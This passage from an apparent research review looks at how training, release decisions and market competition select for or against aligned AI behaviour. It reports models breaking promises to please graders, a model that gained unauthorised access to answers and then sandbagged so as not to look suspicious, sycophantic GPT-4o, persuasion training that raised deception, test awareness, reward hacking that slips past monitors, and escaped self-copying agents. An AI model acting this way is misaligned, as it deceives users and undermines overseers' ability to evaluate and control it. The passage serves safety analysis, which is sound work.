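The models also seem to conflict on how accurate people's judgments must be. Lo and Zhao find that 90% accuracy can sustain some alignment, while Ely and Szentes find that anything short of perfect transparency leads to disaster. The results differ mainly because Lo and Zhao's copies choose between two clearly different actions, which people can tell apart equally well in every lineage, whereas Ely and Szentes allow deviations so small that buyers almost never detect them. Evaluation may therefore protect better against an agent that skips all its fraud checks than against a series of versions that each skip slightly more.

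These details matter least to the conclusion that aligned agents need a benefit their less aligned rivals don't share. They also matter little to the warnings about testing and penalties, because in every model where evaluators decide which systems spread, selection favours what the evaluators measure. The predictions of human extinction are much less secure because they depend on specific effects of AI on human population growth, which nobody has measured.

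#### What researchers have measured

The competitive disadvantage of being aligned is the parameter closest to having been measured. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four language models with versions whose tendency to refuse requests had been largely removed, using harmless questions that looked sensitive, such as those that often cause needless refusals. They measured the disadvantage by how often another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the less restricted version more helpful. It was generally larger in other languages than in English, and much of it came from less informative answers, not just refusals.

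This measures a loss of helpfulness, not the loss of growth in Lo and Zhao's formula. If judges preferred the less restricted version in 60% of comparisons, that wouldn't show how many customers would switch to it. The questions were also chosen to trigger safety training, so the loss of helpfulness is probably smaller in ordinary use.

Some forms of alignment may put agents at little competitive disadvantage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "safety tax" for the lost capability and extra work that a safety method causes. Its method, which adds artificial documents to a model's early training data, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. If a method's safety tax is close to zero, even a small reward for alignment can protect the agents trained with it from less aligned competitors.

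No one has directly measured the other main parameters. Lo and Zhao know of no record of how often failures eliminate every copy except those that someone restores. To test how much their conclusions depend on such unknowns, they tried 400,000 combinations of illustrative values, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations, and in 36.4% when people also offered a reward of 20% in normal generations. These percentages aren't probabilities of real outcomes, because Lo and Zhao assumed the ranges of values.

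If removing a particular safeguard was safe enough to test, a company could measure more directly how much alignment slows an agent type's growth. It could offer the agent with the safeguard to one randomly chosen group of customers and without it to another, then compare recruitment and retention.

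## Evidence on competition and alignment, and ways to change the outcome

Suppose a customer-service agent often marks unresolved complaints as resolved. This habit could have become common in three ways. Training may have strengthened the habit because it raised the model's scores. The developer may have released the version that had it. Or retailers may have renewed that agent's contracts more often than an honest agent's. A finding about one of these processes is weak evidence about the others, because behaviors compete in training, model versions compete for release, and agents compete for contracts.

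| Process | What competes | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model's possible answers | The program or person that scores them |
| Release | Candidate versions of a model | The developer |
| Competition after release | Deployed agents | Customers and users |

Training and market selection can also favour opposite traits. Brennan and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train agents in sandboxes, where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. After release, a platform may cut off an agent that breaks a rule. An agent could therefore learn to break rules in training and then be removed from the market for doing so.

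### Traits that spread during training

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that Price's equation describes this process, with answers as the population. The effect of selection is then the covariance between an answer's trait score and its change in probability, which is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more probable.

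The equation's other term, the average change between parent and offspring, is zero for a trait visible in the answer, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of those answers 10% more probable. Flattery then rises to 22%, even if the grader rewarded only something that tended to accompany it. Soubki and colleagues call this indirect spread "trait hitchhiking".

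They tested the equation on a very small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test if the original suggestions were right at least half the time, but not if they were right a quarter of the time or less. Random guessing is also right a quarter of the time, so the habit spread only where following suggestions earned more reward than guessing. A larger model that could do the arithmetic would gain less from following suggestions.

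The equation needs the model from both before and after each step, so it explains a change without forecasting it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to forecast changes from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. In each batch, a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to show it, increases by:

learning constant × share of answers showing the behaviour × its average score advantage

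Predictions that combined a behaviour's starting share with its advantage were more accurate than predictions from the starting share alone. Under the formula, training also differs from a market because a behaviour in 1% of answers gains weight only a tenth as fast as one in 10% with the same advantage. A harmful behaviour that starts rare enough may therefore stay rare throughout training, even if the grader favours it.

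#### Reward-seeking

A model could also learn a more general strategy of doing whatever it expects the grader to reward, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Training can't favour one over the other in those cases, just as selection can't favour Mice over Retaliators when the two behave identically.

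To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Saved version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
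|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding tests, the model also sided more often with the grader over users and developers as training went on. Its choices between other authorities changed much less, so training seems to have increased its sensitivity to graders in particular. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

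The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these results describe one stage of development and not the o3 that customers used. The effect may also depend on the model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

One possible reason for the difference is the variety of tasks in training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 training steps evenly among different kinds of task. With 10 kinds, a habit that helps in only one gets 100 steps of reinforcement, and with 100 kinds it gets 10. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, so it gets all 1,000 steps either way.

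In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. Developers can't simply avoid varied training, because it produces more capable models.

Most arguments about such training pressures are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

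Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task, but similar motives may be at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted its developer to keep it might avoid a suspiciously high score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its score might do the same to avoid a penalty, so the case doesn't show which motive the model had. Redwood Research makes an argument about which motives to test for but doesn't measure how common they are.

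### A developer's choice of release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

User approval favoured the update both in training and in testing before release. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and those users seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert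 testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

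OpenAI's update changed the model in two days for ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 500 million according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A developer can therefore make a type common without the type having to invade from rarity, winning users one at a time, and can remove it almost as quickly.

The A/B test showed that people liked the update at first, but not whether they would have kept using it. The later protests over GPT-4o's removal and the small share of users who still chose it in 2026 don't show whether flattery keeps users, because the model differed from its successors in more than flattery. A developer could measure this directly by randomly assigning users to a more or less flattering version and comparing how many remained after several months.

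### Competition for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models to win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages.

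El and Zou trained the model in two ways. The first used the messages that most of the audience preferred, and the second also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for harmful content.

In the table, the gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%. False claims are product misrepresentations in sales, and disinformation in elections and on social media. The last column covers populist rhetoric in elections and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. The harms are shown as percentages of messages before and after training.

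| Setting and model | Trained on | Gain, in points | False claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Choices | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | – |
| Sales, Qwen | Choices and comments | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | – |
| Sales, Llama | Choices | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | – |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | – |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices | 2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | 26.69 → 30.01 |
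| Elections, Qwen | Choices and comments | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 26.69 → 29.87 |
| Elections, Llama | Choices | 4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.45 |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices | 5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 | 1.60 → 1.69 |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 1.60 → 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | Choices | 2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 | 0.98 → 1.24 |
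| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Every kind of harm increased except Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell with both methods. The increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

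The study's best-known figures exaggerate how closely gains and harms go together. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain (Llama) with another's harms (Qwen). The largest increase, 188.6% more disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts.

The added deception can explain only part of the success. When Llama trained on choices alone, its sales win rate rose by 6.26 points while misrepresentation rose by 0.13 points. Even if every extra misrepresentation had turned a certain loss into a win, 6.13 points would still have come from something else. Some of that could be exaggeration that GPT-4o didn't flag, but some was probably better writing. Qwen's false sales claims rose by more than half with almost no gain in sales, so they look more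 like a hitchhiking trait than one that customers rewarded. On social media, Qwen's extra disinformation could explain at most about two-fifths of its largest gain.

The models in this experiment changed because El and Zou trained them, not because customers switched supplier, but the win rates can also serve as payoffs in the payoff rule. A resident wins half its contests against its own copies, so a newcomer that wins 56% against the resident has a lead of six points and can invade. People preferred the product descriptions of one trained Llama model to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience.

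This result covers only the first choice between two messages. Nobody in the experiment received the product, returned it or warned other buyers, so deception could not hurt the seller later.

### What could hold less aligned agents back

Deception could reduce an agent's renewals. Suppose 100 retailers enter a market each year, and a deceptive agent wins 56 of them while an honest one wins 44. If 80% of the honest agent's customers renew each year, they stay for five years on average, and the agent ends up with 220 contracts. If only 70% of the deceptive agent's customers renew, they stay for 3.3 years on average, and it ends up with 187. The deceptive agent ends up with fewer contracts than the honest one if its renewal rate is below about 75%.

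The calculation assumes that customers can discover the deception. A shopper can see that a watch case isn't silicone, but a retailer that relies on its agent's own records may never learn that complaints went unresolved. Reliability may be one reason many buyers choose closed models over much cheaper open ones, but usage records don't separate its effect from those of support, security or familiarity.

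Legal liability can also reduce a deceptive agent's growth. El and Zou note that US law prohibits deceptive sales practices, but that the public bears most of the harm unless a court holds the company responsible. Their sales figures allow a rough estimate of the penalty needed. Per 10,000 pitches, the Llama model trained on choices won 626 extra sales and made 13 extra misrepresentations. If each sale earned $10, penalties for those 13 misrepresentations would have to offset a gain of $6,260.

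If a company could avoid the extra misrepresentations only by giving up the new model, it would take an expected penalty of about $480 per misrepresentation to make it do so. But if it could remove those 13 pitches and keep the rest, it would lose at most $130, so an expected penalty of $10 each would be enough. The actual penalties would have to be 100 times larger if regulators caught one misrepresentation in a hundred. Liability therefore works much better when developers can remove a harmful trait without losing the useful ones that come with it.

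Developers can also withdraw an agent, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. OpenAI was watching for complaints, and the update's faults were obvious within days. An agent with a fault that appears in one call in ten thousand could spread widely before anyone had a reason to withdraw it.

### Measures and the growth terms they change

Suppose an honest customer-service agent adds 10% to its contracts each month and loses 6%. A dishonest one also adds 10% but loses only 2%, because its false records make retailers more likely to renew. The dishonest agent's invasion fitness is then 0.04 a month, its 8% growth minus the honest agent's 4%. Reducing the dishonest agent's gains, increasing its losses or helping the honest agent grow can reverse this advantage. Preventing dishonest versions from reaching the market also helps, but doesn't change which type grows faster once both are on sale.

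#### Release gates and tests

A release gate is a check that a new version must pass before launch. Suppose a developer produces two dishonest versions a year and its gate catches 90% of them. On average, one gets through every five years. That version's fitness is still 0.04 a month, so its ratio to the honest agent doubles about every 17 months.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial stage for interested users. The incident is evidence that blocking launches this way could work, since expert testers had noticed a problem before launch. But the policy can fail if the company overrides such warnings, as OpenAI did when it gave more weight to users' approval.

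Eicher's simulations suggest that changing the tests works best when the evaluators also improve. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes research by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that open models increasingly mention that they may be in a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are. Such remarks roughly doubled between two versions of OLMo whose only difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, so further training can weaken a test even if the test stays the same.

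#### Audits

An audit after release can increase the dishonest agent's losses. If auditors caused retailers to cancel another 5% of the agent's contracts each month, it would lose 7% a month instead of 2%, and its invasion fitness would fall to −0.01. An audit that found the same problems but led to no cancellations would not affect its growth.

Automated auditors could make frequent checks practical. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find hidden behaviours in other models. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. But in their first attempts, training selected for auditors that manufactured alarming findings or stated conclusions they hadn't established, because those reports scored well. Rosu and Wang also cite evidence that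 the automated auditors developers use today largely fail against models deliberately trained to resist them.

#### Rewards for verified conduct

A retailer could pay its agent's supplier only for complaints that customers confirm as resolved, and recommend suppliers that do well on this measure. If that raised the honest agent's recruitment from 10% to 15% a month, the dishonest agent's fitness would again be −0.01. The measure would fail if the agent could pressure customers into confirming.

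Developers can apply the same idea in training. The strongest evidence comes from Soubki and colleagues, whose model didn't learn to follow wrong suggestions when following suggestions earned no more reward than guessing. A developer who knows which trait to prevent could therefore choose training tasks in which that trait earns no extra reward. Soubki and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an undesirable trait, though they didn't test this.

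In Lo and Zhao's model, heavy penalties can favour agents that fake compliance. Similarly, punishing detected cheating during training can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

Hu and colleagues don't penalise cheating when a monitor detects it. Instead, they store what the model learns from that answer in a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In terms of Price's equation, this prevents the trait from passing to the released version, rather than making it less rewarding. Deleting the parameters could remove even cheating that the monitor missed, while the model still learned its intended task. They tested this only with small models and simple monitors, so it may work less well where the cheating a monitor misses has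 little in common with the kind it catches.

#### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Under invasion analysis, stopping any one type takes less control than this. If each escaped agent makes 0.5 copies a month and people shut down 60% of agents a month, the type's population shrinks. But a variant that is twice as hard to find loses only 30% a month, so its population grows. Incomplete control could therefore stop the first agents to escape but not their descendants.

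The agents could improve without waiting for random changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could predict what it needed to copy itself, then find and add the code, much as bacteria acquire genes from other lineages. A test of whether an agent can copy itself today would then be a poor guide to what it could do next month.

Boudry and other critics doubt that AI is close to escaping control, but the two sides agree on why copying matters. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) accepts that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on whether systems reach human-level intelligence. An agent that was good enough at copying itself could spread without being that capable.

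Central control would be hard to apply to models whose weights are already public. It also wouldn't address selection by the people in control. OpenAI decided when to deploy and withdraw GPT-4o, but still released the sycophantic version because users liked it.

#### Invasion tests before launch

A developer could also test whether the market favours a less aligned variant before one appears. It would simulate the agents already on sale, then add a few copies of its new agent and some near-copies that lack one safeguard. If the near-copies increased in number faster, the developer would know that rivals have an incentive to remove that safeguard, and that buyers need a reason to prefer agents that keep it.

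El and Zou found that simulated choices closely matched human ones, which suggests that such a test can predict which agent people choose first. To predict renewals, the test would also have to simulate what customers discover later. The agents would need to behave in the test as they would in a real market, but they may not. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between a grader and its users was a test, and sided with the users.

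The results could also be misused, because a list of the safeguards that drive customers away is equally useful to a company that wants to remove them. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by running the test and checking that the released agent still has every safeguard.
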